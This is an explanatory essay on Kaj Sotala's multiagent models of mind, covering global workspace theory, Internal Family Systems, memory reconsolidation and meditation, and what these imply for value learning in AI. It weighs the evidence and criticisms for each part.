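# Kaj Sotala's multiagent models of mind and what they imply for human values

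## Early 2019: a shared workspace and protective subagents

*Multiagent Models of Mind* is a series of 22 posts by Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer and researcher who had written for about a decade on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The series describes a person as a collection of subsystems, or "subagents", that compete and cooperate to determine what the person thinks and does. Sotala had support from the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), a group that worked on preventing large-scale suffering in the far future. The institute's archive lists the series as Sotala (2019), *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, and dates it to 7 January 2019. The last post appeared in December 2023.

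Much theorizing about AI and human values starts from the opposite picture, in which a person is one agent with one set of goals. Mathematically, the person has a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that the person's choices look like attempts to get the highest expected number. Value learning is the project of having an AI infer what people value and act on it, so that nobody has to program the values in. If a person is maximizing something, an observer who sees enough of their choices can work out what it is. But when someone means to write an essay all afternoon and watches videos instead, an observer can't tell from the choices alone whether the person prefers videos or is making a mistake.

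In *Sequence introduction*, Sotala calls the one-agent picture a "leaky abstraction". In programming, an abstraction hides a thing's details so that people can ignore them, and it leaks when those details change the thing's behavior anyway. Sotala grants that treating people as agents with beliefs and goals often works, but he thinks LessWrong's founding essays relied too heavily on this picture. If humans are goal-directed agents, cognitive biases are the natural place to look for irrationality, so the essays focused on them. In his view, learning about biases turned out not to make people much more effective. He gives no data for that, but the example of the essay-avoider is enough to justify looking underneath the abstraction.

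Sotala's early definition of "subagent" was broad enough to include a thermostat. A subagent needed only values of some kind, a model of the world (which could be bare sensory input) and a way of choosing actions.

### One conscious item at a time

To explain how subagents interact, Sotala borrows global workspace theory from *Consciousness and the Brain* (2014), by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. In this theory, many specialized processes run in parallel, outside awareness. A brain-wide network, the workspace, holds one item at a time and makes it available to all the other processes at once. The contents of the workspace are roughly the contents of consciousness. For example, while a person is absorbed in a task, an auditory region keeps monitoring the room. After a sudden bang, that region pushes the sound into the workspace, and the sound replaces the task.

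Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people see a stimulus only some of the time. Antoine Del Cul, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene (2007) flashed a digit on a screen and followed it with a mask, a second pattern that can keep the first from reaching awareness. They varied the gap between the two in small steps while recording electrical activity from the scalp. People mostly missed the digit when the gap was shorter than about 50 milliseconds and saw it when the gap was longer, with an abrupt change between the two. Visual areas processed the digit extensively in the first 250 milliseconds even when people didn't report seeing it. A later burst of activity across frontal, parietal and temporal cortex, after about 270 milliseconds, tracked whether they reported seeing it. Workspace theorists call this late amplification "ignition".

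A supporter of the theory helped run that experiment. Six years after Sotala began, the Cogitate Consortium published a tougher test in *Nature*. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested the workspace theory against integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole and places it mainly at the back of the brain. Proponents of both theories agreed in advance on predictions and on what would count as passing, and neutral teams did the research. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The teams scanned 120 of them with fMRI, measured the brain's magnetic fields in 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skull in 34.

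Workspace theory predicted that prefrontal cortex would carry the content of what people saw, and that it would ignite twice, when the picture appeared and again when it vanished. The results supported only part of this. Using the electrodes inside the skull, the researchers could tell faces from objects in prefrontal activity with about 70% accuracy, for a window of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. At the back of the brain, accuracy was over 95% for about as long as the picture lasted. But prefrontal activity showed almost no trace of which way a face was pointing, and the second ignition generally failed to appear. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) points out that insensitive instruments can't explain the missing second ignition, because the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the pictures appeared. Integrated information theory did no better, since the sustained synchrony it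 predicted within posterior cortex was missing. The consortium declined to name a winner, and workspace proponents published their own reading of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) has since laid out a test of the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

This doesn't undermine most of what Sotala takes from the theory. He needs parallel processes, a bottleneck and a broadcast, and he never says that the bottleneck is in prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues note that they tested the proposed brain locations, and that a theorist could change the locations and keep the computational core.

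Two of his uses of the theory are more vulnerable. First, Sotala equates what is in the workspace with what is conscious, and he uses this to explain why people can't see some of their own subagents and why bringing a painful memory to mind lets the rest of the brain revise it. If people consciously see which way a face is pointing while the supposed hub of the workspace barely registers it, either the equation is wrong or the hub is somewhere else. Second, his model depends on how long an item stays in the workspace, and the missing second ignition counts against the theory's account of how an item leaves. However, the participants were looking at pictures, and none had to hold on to an intention despite a competing fear, which is the case Sotala cares about.

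### A robot that is afraid of stoves

In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, the third post, Sotala designs an imaginary robot that learns by reinforcement, trying things and repeating what brings reward. This works in a simulation, where mistakes do no damage. In a real kitchen, the robot may wreck itself, or it may narrowly avoid doing so, forget the incident, and do the same thing again.

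Sotala adds a memory that the robot can't lose, an idea borrowed from a 2016 paper by Zachary Lipton and colleagues. The memory holds danger states, which are situations that came just before a catastrophe. If getting burned is the catastrophe, reaching for the stove is a danger state. Nobody can list every catastrophe beforehand, so the robot has sensors for damage and low battery. When their combined distress signal crosses a threshold, the robot drops its other priorities and escapes the situation, then stores the situation and the moments leading up to it.

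Next the robot replays the stored memory to train a fear model, which estimates how likely a new situation is to end the same way. The fear model reacts to imagined situations as well as real ones, so the robot shies away from even planning to touch a stove. The model also generalizes, sometimes too far. Sotala compares this to Little Albert, the baby in a famous experiment who heard a frightening noise whenever he saw a rat and came to fear furry things in general.

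A fear model activates only when danger is already close. That works for hazards like a hot stove, but it is too late for threats that hunt the robot, such as the protesters against technological unemployment Sotala imagines, some of them carrying flamethrowers. He therefore pairs each fear model with a manager, a subprogram that learns which actions would eventually activate the fear model and blocks them early. If the fear model responds to the protesters' clothing, for example, the manager keeps the robot away from their headquarters. The manager is based on a 2017 paper by William Saunders and colleagues, in which a human overseer vetoes dangerous actions and a second model learns to predict the vetoes. Sotala also adds firefighters, which get the robot out of the situation quickly once a fear model has activated.

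Two more subagents complete the design. A default planning subagent looks for the action expected to bring the most reward, and it has few votes. A self-narrative agent watches what the robot does and describes it as the actions of a single character, as in "I, Robby the Robot, made breakfast".

At each time-step, every subagent can submit a mental object to the workspace, such as a feeling of fear or an intention to make breakfast. Subagents that submit the same object pool their votes. The system then picks one object at random, with probability proportional to its votes, and that object fills the workspace for the time-step. The more strongly a fear model is activated, the more votes it gets. If an intention to act stays in the workspace for several consecutive time-steps, the motor system carries it out.

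Because of that last condition, gaining votes raises an intention's chance of being carried out more than proportionally. Suppose, with illustrative numbers that are not Sotala's, that the intention to cook has 2 of 10 votes and must win three draws in a row. Its chance of doing so in any given three steps is 0.2³ = 0.008. If an ally moves 4 more votes to cooking, the chance becomes 0.6³ = 0.216. Tripling the votes makes the action 27 times as likely, and the average wait until the robot starts cooking falls from 155 steps to about 9. Blocking an action takes far fewer votes, since a subagent with only 3 of the 10 has a probability of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of winning at least one of three draws and so interrupting the run.

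Hidden managers follow almost directly from this design, because subagents can't see each other, only what reaches the workspace. A manager can block a proposal by backing a competing one, without submitting any objection of its own. If a curious subagent proposes poking the stove while the planner proposes cooking dinner, a manager that guards against burns will learn that voting for dinner keeps the poking out. The manager and the planner end up as allies, though neither has any representation of the other. From the inside, this kind of blocking may look like a puzzling lack of interest, or like forgetting the same errand four times. The self-narrative agent has no access to the cause, so it records that Robby is sometimes forgetful.

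The same setup produces procrastination. The planner repeatedly concludes that some action would be good, but keeps losing to the manager. It can try one strategy after another to get the robot moving, but they all fail as long as its plans don't account for the manager. Sotala strongly suspects that much human procrastination works this way, and his next posts build the idea into a theory of akrasia, acting against one's own better judgment.

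The worst failure occurs when managers and firefighters learn to quiet the fear model without making the robot safer. Sotala treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once something optimizes for it. If thinking about the protesters' headquarters triggers the fear, a manager may block the thought, which leaves the robot unable to plan around the danger. A firefighter may learn that engrossing pictures drown out the fear of the stove. The robot then begins to fear never getting anything done, which activates a second firefighter that has also learned to use the pictures. The robot is stuck until the stove fear fades, the first firefighter stands down, and the fear of failure finally drives it to make breakfast in a panic. An AI that inferred the robot's values from how it spent the morning would mistake this avoidance of fear for a love of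 pictures.

### From the robot to the therapy

The post uses the robot to illustrate an existing theory of people, Internal Family Systems (IFS), which is a school of psychotherapy developed by Richard Schwartz. IFS had more than 12,000 trained clinicians in 2022, according to *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention* (2025). It treats the mind as a set of parts. Exiles hold the memory of painful events that the person could not handle at the time, such as a romantic rejection. Managers keep the exiles from surfacing, for example by making sure the person never asks anyone out. Firefighters take over if an exile surfaces anyway, for example by making the person drink. Managers and firefighters are together called protectors. The therapist helps the client talk with the protectors until they give access to the exile, and then shows the exile that the old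 situation is over.

Sotala had looked IFS up on Wikipedia and dismissed it as nonsense twice before changing his mind, and his version partly answers his own earlier objections. In Schwartz's account, parts split off from a core Self that would otherwise be damaged, and protectors shield the mind from the exiles' pain. Sotala had objected that evolution would be unlikely to build a mind that bad news could damage. In his version, the mind isn't damaged. An exile is information about a painful event, stored separately so that the warning can't get lost. Protectors work to keep the person out of the situation, and sparing them the pain is a by-product that sometimes takes priority.

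His other departure concerns the Self, which IFS describes as a calm, curious and compassionate center that everybody has beneath the parts. Sotala couldn't see how one subagent among many could be the true one. Then he looked at the procedure for reaching the Self. A person checks whether they are blended with a part, which means experiencing its thoughts and feelings as simply their own, or as plain facts. If so, they get some distance from it, perhaps by picturing the part across the room. They repeat this until no blended part remains, and whatever is left is the Self. Sotala concludes that the Self is how the whole system runs when no subagent has a disproportionate share of the votes, rather than being a part itself. In his view, each protector is a priority override on the mind's default calm and curiosity, and a person who seems to lack a Self has only built up a long list of situations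 that count as unsafe.

This is a tidier theory than Schwartz's, but it is still a just-so story about a robot, as Sotala acknowledges. He presents the post as an argument that something like IFS *could* be true, not that it is. He believed it for personal reasons. Before reading up on IFS, he had run into things that the theory turned out to predict, and it had helped him and people he knew. He also noted that there was little peer-reviewed evidence beyond a few papers with "pilot study" or "proof-of-concept" in the title.

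There is a little more evidence now. One of those proof-of-concept papers was a randomized trial in which Nancy Shadick and colleagues (2013) assigned 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis to either IFS or an education program. The IFS group did better on pain and physical function. In *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems*, Ally, Veltz and colleagues (2026) studied trauma, which is closer to what the theory is about. They followed 30 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder through a 16-week online group program that included six to eight individual sessions. Twenty-four finished the study. Their symptoms fell, and their self-compassion rose, as did their "decentering", the ability to observe a thought as a thought. Patients who gained more on those two measures tended to see larger drops in symptoms.

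But the patients rated themselves before and after, with no comparison group, so the passage of time or attention from clinicians could account for some or all of the change. Ally and colleagues say they aimed to find targets that larger randomized trials could test. Decentering sounds a lot like unblending, which is encouraging for Sotala's account, but mindfulness programs also teach decentering without using the idea of parts.

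### Does anyone need the parts?

PJ Eby, a longtime LessWrong commenter who helps clients change their habits and emotional reactions, pressed that point in the comments. He objected that dividing a person into many little people explains nothing, because each little person is as mysterious as the whole person. He offered an explanation of exiles, firefighters and managers that doesn't involve parts. In his account, some experiences are so painful that people refuse to have them again. Any behavior that keeps such an experience out of mind brings relief, which reinforces the behavior. Depending on a person's history, the result is denial, distraction, or a lifelong plan to be so perfect that no one could reject them.

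Eby also thought the vocabulary did harm. Someone who says that a part "wants" to keep a person safe will expect more flexible and strategic behavior than a trigger and a habit can produce. He pointed out that people can often disrupt a critical inner voice by imagining the same words in a squeaky or seductive tone, which shouldn't work if the voice came from an agent intent on criticizing. He also thought the theory ruled out little, since a believer can always postulate another part to explain another behavior.

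Sotala first replied that the robot's subagents were simple learners, not little people, and that they push objects into consciousness and adjust according to what works. He also defended the categories of manager and firefighter as useful. Their different triggers, he argued, explain why a mind that dreads losing social standing would also keep strengthening habits that lower it, which plain reinforcement would not lead anyone to expect. Eby was not persuaded, and he seems to have been right on this point. Ordinary reinforcement produces such contradictions all the time, as in the standard example of addiction, because immediate relief counts for more than later harm.

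By the end of October 2019, Sotala had turned his side of the exchange into a post. In it he conceded that IFS is not great reductionism. He said that his own language had slightly misled him when he described the subagents themselves as doing the learning, and that he would now write the robot post differently, with the overall system learning when to activate which response. But he still thought the two descriptions were compatible. "A manager scans for threats and acts when it finds one" and "a stored pattern matches the input and triggers a stored action" make the same predictions, and the second seemed to him to describe how the first is implemented. He also defended the language of parts as practical, because it is easy to learn and leads people to ask what a bad habit is for before they try to delete it. Eby had accepted all along that parts can be a useful metaphor in therapy, so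 the two were left disagreeing mostly about how often the metaphor misleads.

Sotala restated his position in June 2022, in *My current take on Internal Family Systems “parts”*. He describes parts as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times, which are more than a metaphor but less than full-blown subminds. His example is a client with a "confuser" part, which muddles the client's thinking whenever something unpleasant comes up. Sotala doesn't believe there is a sentient confuser. In his account, the client once felt uncomfortable and happened to become confused, the discomfort left the workspace, and a learning process kept using confusion to get relief. When the therapist asks to speak to the confuser, the client retrieves the stored prediction that confusion will bring relief. Once that prediction is in the workspace, other systems with better ways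 to get relief can alter it. In posts from October 2019, he had already tied this step to research on how memories change when people recall them.

In this version, even the "child parts" of IFS are partly literal. Sotala suspects that if the client learned the trick at six, the brain stored a partial snapshot of its state at the time, so talking to the confuser does bring back something of the six-year-old. He still recommends treating the part as a real child who deserves sympathy, because this attaches an experience of being understood to a memory of being lonely and misunderstood, and the old rule about avoiding such situations can then lapse. The advice is pure IFS, but the mechanism behind it, a learned response with a trigger and a prediction, is very close to what Eby had been asking for.

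## 2019 to 2021: inner conflict, emotional memory and meditation

A crowd of competing subagents could easily fail to produce sensible behavior at all. Sotala takes up this problem in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (March 2019), where he notes that many ways of combining several agents' preferences don't yield a consistent ordering. He gives no example, but it's easy to make one up. Suppose that three subagents rank three ways to spend an evening:

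| Subagent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | write | run | rest |
| Health | run | rest | write |
| Comfort | rest | write | run |

Ambition and comfort prefer writing to running, ambition and health prefer running to resting, and health and comfort prefer resting to writing. If these three subagents decide by majority vote, a person who sits down to write will switch to resting, then get up to run, then return to the desk before leaving the house.

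Most people don't live like this, and Sotala points out that the median adult in a developed country survives into old age and usually raises some children. He calls a person coherent if they switch to a better strategy for their goals once they become aware of it. Someone who does the chores in a slow order is still coherent if they change the order once a friend points out that it's slow. The puzzle is why some people see a better strategy and carry on as before.

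### Bids and weights

Sotala's answer borrows a model by the neuroscientist Peter Redgrave and others of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. In this model, many brain systems send the basal ganglia bids for or against particular actions. A strong bid causes the basal ganglia to inhibit the systems behind rival bids, weakening those bids further until one action dominates. Sotala imagines someone eating at a restaurant in Jurassic Park. While the meal is going well, the hunger system's bids keep the threat system inhibited. When two velociraptors come in through the window, the threat system's bid becomes much stronger, the hunger system is inhibited instead, and the diner runs. Sotala's imaginary robot used a different rule, picking the winner by lottery.

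Reinforcement learning gives more weight to bids from subsystems whose past bids were successful, and Sotala suggests that another system may track which subsystem predicts best in which situation. The brain also gives some concerns, such as immediate survival, more weight than others, such as creative exploration. He argues that this amounts to an implicit expected-utility calculation, in which each bid reflects a subsystem's estimate of how likely an action is to be best and the weights represent how much the outcome matters.

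Adding up weighted bids removes the voting cycle. Each option gets a single total, so if writing beats running and running beats resting, writing must also beat resting. But this holds only while the weights stay fixed, and in Sotala's model they change with the situation, so the same person can favor writing at noon and resting at nine.

An example with invented numbers shows how a protector can outbid a confident planner. A woman is thinking of asking her boss for a raise. Her planning subagent is 90% sure that asking will go well, and its concern has a weight of 1, so it bids 0.9 in favor. A protector that formed when her parents punished her for making demands sees only a 20% chance of a humiliating refusal, but its concern has a weight of 10, so it bids 2 against, and she doesn't ask. She would ask only if the protector's estimate fell below 9% or other subagents added more than 1.1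 to the planner's side. Sotala thinks a vivid hope helps people change because it recruits other subagents in this way. Picturing oneself strong and healthy activates subagents that care about strength and health, and they bid for exercise to the extent that they predict it will work.

The woman is right to keep quiet if the protector's figures are correct, but if the real risk of humiliation is 1%, she is making a mistake about her boss. Someone watching her can't tell which is the case, because a 20% risk with a weight of 10 produces the same bid as a certainty with a weight of 2. Her choice reveals only the product of a belief and a value, which is the same difficulty that arose with the essay-avoider.

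### Eric's protectors

A person can also accumulate protectors, as in Sotala's example of Eric. Eric learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe, so a protector makes him agree to whatever anyone asks. This worked at home, but as an adult he promises so much that he has no time for his own needs. Saying no still feels dangerous, so a second protector keeps him away from situations where people might ask for things. He can't avoid them all, and eventually a third protector brings on exhaustion and depression, which give him a socially acceptable reason for breaking his promises. Eric goes on saying yes and apologizing, and people learn not to ask him for anything important.

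Each protector fixes a problem that the previous one caused. Sotala thinks most people's arrangements work tolerably well because the planning subagent learns to work around them. They fail under heavy stress, or when a person's circumstances change so much that the old fixes no longer work. One protector then sets off the next until the person can no longer plan. Eric is fictional, and a man who has promised too much to too many people might simply be worn out. The post offers no evidence that depression ever begins as an excuse.

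Sotala concludes that changing a behavior requires three things. The mind as a whole must assign a high enough probability to the new behavior being better. No heavily weighted subagent, such as a protector, can assign a high probability to its being bad. And the person needs enough slack in their life to try it. Akrasia, he writes, "is subagent disagreement about what to do". On this view, people who can't drop a bad habit don't really know that dropping it would be good, because some of their subsystems aren't convinced.

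Sotala's model predicts that a new habit will be easy to adopt if its benefits are quick and obvious. It will be hard if the benefits are remote, if the person has only read about them (as when studies of junk food compete with the experience of eating it), or if the old habit is occasionally very rewarding. For example, Sotala says that checking a phone out of boredom is usually worse than letting the mind wander, but now and then it turns up an excellent article. The model also predicts that stress will push people back toward old habits. In support, he quotes a 2010 review by Redgrave and colleagues, which reports that rats under chronic stress keep performing a trained response even when its outcome has lost its value.

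But Redgrave and colleagues explain their findings with a habitual and a goal-directed mode of control, and need no protectors. Eby's complaint that a believer can always postulate parts applies to the protectors Sotala adds. Whether or not the woman asks for her raise, Sotala's model can explain the outcome by how strongly a protector objected. Sotala's idea of coherence is too forgiving in the same way, because very little behavior would fail to count as coherent. Sotala says that when a protector rates a promising plan as terrible, the plan isn't better from the point of view of the whole system, so rejecting it is coherent.

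The theory could be proven wrong if somebody had to identify the protector beforehand. A therapist could write down the outcome that a client fears, help the client discover that it doesn't happen, and see whether the habit tied to that fear disappears without further effort while the client's other habits stay. The therapy that Sotala turned to next works roughly like this, although nobody ran it as a test of his model.

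### Rewriting an emotional belief

In May 2019, in a post on integrating disagreeing subagents, Sotala described akrasia as a conflict between beliefs that the brain has never brought together. Sometimes noticing the conflict is enough. When it isn't, he suggests techniques such as Internal Double Crux, in which a person has two sides of themselves take turns explaining what they know. This account doesn't explain why putting two beliefs side by side should change either of them. That October, Sotala summarized *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, in which Ecker, Ticic and Hulley offer a mechanism.

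One of the book's cases is Richard, who constantly doubted himself at work even though he was good at his job. His therapist asked him to imagine making a useful comment in a meeting and feeling confident about it. Richard became uncomfortable. He felt that people would hate him if he spoke like that, as they had hated his domineering father. His self-doubt kept him from becoming like his father. The therapist wrote this belief on a card for him to read between sessions. Soon afterwards, Richard kept a good idea to himself in a meeting, then watched a colleague confidently propose the same thing without anyone minding. In the next session, the therapist had him recall that moment while keeping in mind his certainty that people hate anyone who is confident. After a few repetitions, the old belief no longer felt true.

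According to Ecker and his coauthors, this worked through memory reconsolidation. When a person vividly reactivates a memory, it becomes open to change for a time. If the person has an experience that contradicts the memory during that period, the brain stores the revised version. They hold that the new learning erases the old instead of just suppressing it.

Reconsolidation itself is a laboratory finding. Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux (2000) taught rats to fear a tone by following it with a shock. A day later they played the tone again and injected the amygdala, a region central to fear, with a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. In later tests, these rats froze much less at the tone. Rats stayed afraid if they received the drug without hearing the tone again, or six hours after hearing it. Recalling the memory seemed to make it unstable, so that the brain needed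 new proteins to store it again.

Daniela Schiller and colleagues (2010) reported something similar in people, without drugs. They taught volunteers to expect a shock when they saw a colored square. A day later, they reminded some of them of this, then showed all of them the square repeatedly with no shock. The fear, measured by sweating, did not return the next day if these showings began ten minutes after the reminder, but it did if they began six hours after it or there was no reminder. This mattered because ordinary exposure is thought only to add a second memory that competes with the first, which would explain why fears so often return.

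Other laboratories have had trouble replicating these results. Anastasia Chalkia and colleagues (2020) repeated Schiller's procedure in a preregistered study, and the reminder gave no lasting protection. Laura Luyten and colleagues (2021) gave rats several different drugs after the reminder and found no loss of fear with any of them, although they injected the drugs into the body rather than directly into the amygdala. Defenders of reconsolidation reply that a reminder must contain some surprise to destabilize a memory. That may well be true, and it fits the therapists' insistence on contradiction, but it also lets defenders explain any failed experiment after the fact.

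Even a robust laboratory effect wouldn't show that the same effect helped Richard. A drug produced it in the rats, without any reinterpretation. Schiller's volunteers had feared a square for one day, whereas Richard had held his belief since childhood. His therapist would see the same improvement if a strong new memory usually overrode the old one. LessWrong's reference page, *Memory Reconsolidation*, describes the link to therapy as speculation. Sotala's model doesn't require erasure, only that experience lower a protector's estimate. But the difference matters for relapse, because a bad enough week at work could bring back Richard's old belief if it is still stored.

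### Trauma as a matter of degree

In *Subagents, trauma and rationality* (August 2019), Sotala explains why ordinary life might not have corrected Richard earlier, even if contradiction is all it takes. A painful event links its details in one memory network. In an example he reproduces, these details include neighbors, motorbikes and the smell of alcohol. Any of them can then set off an alarm, and a strong enough alarm shuts down the reflective thinking that could put the event in context. The person can't revise the memory while it is active, and the rest of the time protectors keep it out of mind. In this account, such unconnected networks look like subagents from outside, because someone who draws on different memories in different situations may seem like a different person in each.

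Sotala calls most of this standard trauma theory, and his main contribution is to put it all on one scale. The scale starts with everyday procrastination, in which two sets of memories pull in different directions. Thoughts that people flinch from are a little further along. For example, someone who has been fined for a few late bills feels a stab of pain at the sight of an envelope, leaves it unopened, and gets another fine. Sotala himself never learned to tie his shoelaces as a child, became embarrassed about it, and well into adulthood thought of himself as someone who preferred shoes without laces. He eventually learned from a video for parents. The scale continues with beliefs such as "there is something wrong with me", which every later rejection seems to confirm, and then post-traumatic stress disorder, in which the memory overwhelms the person. It ends with dissociative identity disorder,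 in which people seem to switch between personalities that don't share memories.

Sotala says he lacks the expertise to judge whether dissociative identity disorder is real, and he makes no strong claims about memories recovered in therapy. The evidence he quotes for suppression is weaker than it first looks. Linda Meyer Williams traced 136 women 17 years after a hospital had recorded their sexual abuse as children, and 38% didn't recall the recorded abuse. But only 12% said they had never been abused, so most of the women who had forgotten that incident remembered another. Women who were younger when they were abused were also more likely to have forgotten it, as one would expect from ordinary forgetting.

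Some specialists would reject the single scale. Moskowitz and van der Hart (2019), in *Historical and contemporary conceptions of trauma-related dissociation*, side with the French psychologist Pierre Janet, who saw dissociation as inherently pathological. That view is hard to reconcile with a scale that starts with avoiding unpaid bills. Nijenhuis and van der Hart (2011), in *Dissociation in Trauma*, had already criticized definitions broad enough to include many common experiences, and Sotala's scale is open to the same criticism. Avoiding a bill and losing all memory of an afternoon might both involve memories that don't connect, but nobody has shown that the second is a more severe form of the first.

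### Watching the mind at work

Meditation, like therapy, is a way to find a hidden conflict. In *Subagents, introspective awareness, and blending*, Sotala draws on a meditation manual, *The Mind Illuminated*, which treats the stream of consciousness as a series of separate moments. Some of those moments are about what the mind has just been doing, and they let a person notice being blended with an angry part.

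*A mechanistic model of meditation* (November 2019) applies this to practice. A meditator follows the breath, gets distracted, notices, and returns, and each round trains the subsystem that monitors consciousness. As the monitoring gets finer, it picks up conflicts and small acts of avoidance that previously went unnoticed, and other subsystems can then respond to them. Sotala had already described a modest version of this in his advice about phones. A person who spends a few weeks just noticing the urge to reach for the phone gives a more goal-directed subagent a chance to bid for something else.

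In May 2020 he turned to the Buddhist idea of no-self. *A non-mystical explanation of “no-self”* includes an exercise in which the reader looks at an object and then tries to find the sensation of being someone who is looking at it. When Sotala does this, he finds a tension behind his eyes that feels like "me". He guesses that a subsystem that tracks the body's location tags this tension as the place where he is, and that the rest of the brain takes the tag literally, like a man reading a map who believes he is the red "YOU ARE HERE" mark. The man can see the mark, so he can't be looking out from it, and the same is true of Sotala and the tension. Enough practice at inspecting the tension makes this contradiction plain to the subsystems that had relied on the tag.

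Understanding the argument doesn't produce the experience of having no sense of self. The post's explanation is that planning needs a starting point, so the brain's planning systems always represent a self that will get from there to the goal. Using them to plan a route to that experience is like using Google Maps to find directions to the state in which Google Maps is off. This would explain why some teachers say that striving for enlightenment gets in its way. Sotala also warns that close attention to unpleasant feelings can make trauma responses worse by disrupting the subsystems that were keeping them in check.

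The posts that follow treat craving as one kind of motivation among others. Ribbonfarm's *Predictable Identities 27* (2020) explains the idea with pizza. A brain that wants pizza predicts its taste. When there's no pizza in the mouth, the person can either get a slice or give up the prediction. Craving makes it harder to give up the prediction, which leaves the mind stuck between two unpleasant interpretations of the world. Sotala thinks a craving involves two false assumptions, that the person must have the thing to be happy or avoid suffering, and that they can't get it without craving it. He thinks the brain can learn from experience that these assumptions are false, and that the person can still keep the goal. Someone may still want pizza and go out for it, without suffering if the shop is closed.

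Sotala accepted some of his readers' criticisms. He had compared suffering to binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and perception flips between them. One reader pointed out that binocular rivalry doesn't hurt, and Sotala agreed that this was a serious problem for the theory as he had described it. Another suspected that craving is just ordinary motivation that has grown strong enough to spoil a person's judgment. Sotala answered that the two felt different in kind, but that this was not strong evidence about how the brain implements them. A reader of the no-self post wrote that its title overreached and that it gave the explanation only in bits and pieces, which Sotala called fair.

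His answer about craving applies to most of the meditation posts. They have some outside support, since the brain has several systems for tracking the body's location, and people can have out-of-body experiences when those systems conflict. But the tension behind the eyes, the fading of the observer and the difference between craving and other wanting all come from what Sotala and other meditators say they notice. *Uniting Contemplative Theory and Scientific Investigation* (Wright, Sanguinetti and colleagues, 2023) reports significant mismatches between meditators' descriptions of their experience and objective measurements such as those of brain states, and a theory built on such descriptions has the same problem. Steven Byrnes's *Awakening / Enlightenment / PNSE* (2024), which covers the same subject, relies on meditation books, conversations with people who say they have awakened, and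 Sotala's own posts, so it isn't an independent check.

Newer research has mostly made the theories more exact. Kavi, Friedman and Patow (2026), in *Thoughtseeds as Latent Causes*, built a computational model of focused-attention meditation that moves between four states: attending to the breath, mind-wandering, noticing the wandering, and redirecting attention. These nearly match the training loop that Sotala described in 2019, which is the least controversial part of his account. Because the model covers where people's attention goes rather than what drives them, it can't be used to determine whether craving is a separate kind of motivation.

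## 2020: two layers of human values

Three years before he began the series, Sotala tried to define what a value-learning AI should learn. His paper *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) starts with how economists use the word "preference". To them, a preference is whatever makes an agent choose one option over another, and they can model the agent's behavior without knowing its reasons. Sotala thinks this makes preferences a poor definition of values, because the reasons matter.

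His best example is a test called Less Is More. A child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and gets the treats from the tray they didn't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. Someone who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they want fewer treats. Choices also don't show whether people like what they want. Wanting and liking depend on distinct processes in the brain, so people can crave things they don't enjoy.

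A record of choices also doesn't show how a person's values will change, or how they apply to anything new. American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the airplane, Congress declared the air a public highway, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. Sotala suggests that this seemed acceptable because landowners lost little and it made air travel possible. Working out that the change would be acceptable required knowing why people wanted to control the air.

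Sotala takes his own definition of values from reinforcement learning. A reward is what an agent receives now, while a value function estimates how much future reward the agent can expect from each situation. A train ticket home isn't rewarding in itself, but it has a high value for someone who is happy at home. Sotala proposes that the brain groups situations that lead to similar rewards under one concept, and that the concept takes on a good or bad feeling that varies with context. In his account, a person's values are the concepts that carry such feelings, and the person comes to care about them for their own sake.

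Some of the evidence fits well. Rats usually dislike intensely salty tastes, but when they are short of salt they both want and like them. People who turn down trips to the zoo because they fear snakes may come to dread any situation where someone might invite them. The bad feeling spreads backward from the snake to whatever might lead to it, much as a learning program passes the value of one situation back to the situations before it.

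An AI that used this definition would first find out what a person's brain treats as rewarding. It would then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. It would also check whether its actions fit the person's values. Sotala wants this check to rule out wireheading, which means producing reward directly in the brain without bringing about anything the person cares about.

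Sotala acknowledges that he ranks liking above wanting on little more than intuition, and that the theory makes no new predictions yet. He says it also can't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, such as an addict's desire not to want the drug. He thought explaining this would require a theory of separate mental modules, which he began writing in 2019.

### Values spread across subagents

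Dividing the mind into subagents made it less clear whose concepts an AI should map. In 2019, Sotala suggested that people's values are scattered across the many models of the world that their subagents hold. He thinks these values are mostly about clusters of sensory experience that the brain has classified as good or bad. For example, a person may use a detailed understanding of other people to get into situations that have made them feel loved before, but they value the experience of feeling loved, and the understanding is only a tool for getting it.

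He similarly describes ethics as an ongoing negotiation. Within one person, ethical principles are terms that all the subagents can broadly accept. Fear or sexual arousal temporarily gives some subagents far more voting power, and a shared principle keeps them from doing something that the others would reverse as soon as the balance shifted back. Principles serve the same purpose between people. On this view, murder is wrong because the overwhelming majority of people would rather live in a society where nobody gets murdered. Sotala therefore sees little use in ranking whole worlds from better to worse, which he compares to asking whether a hammer is better than a saw without saying what the job is.

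The problem with negotiation is that the result depends on who has power. A majority can agree on terms that are terrible for a minority, and a person's strongest protectors can settle on a rule that makes the rest of that person's life miserable. An AI choosing between two plans that affect everyone also has to compare their results somehow, even if it never ranks any other possible worlds.

### The player and the character

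Sotala returned to the problem on 24 January 2020, in a post outside the series that builds on an analogy by the writer Sarah Constantin. In a game such as Dungeons & Dragons, a player designs a character, and the character can use only the abilities the player gave it. Constantin thinks people work similarly. The "player" is the unconscious process that selects a person's strategies, and the "character" is the conscious self that carries them out. For example, if the process has dismissed a task as unimportant, the person experiences this as forgetting it, and if an alliance with someone would be useful, the person experiences this as liking them.

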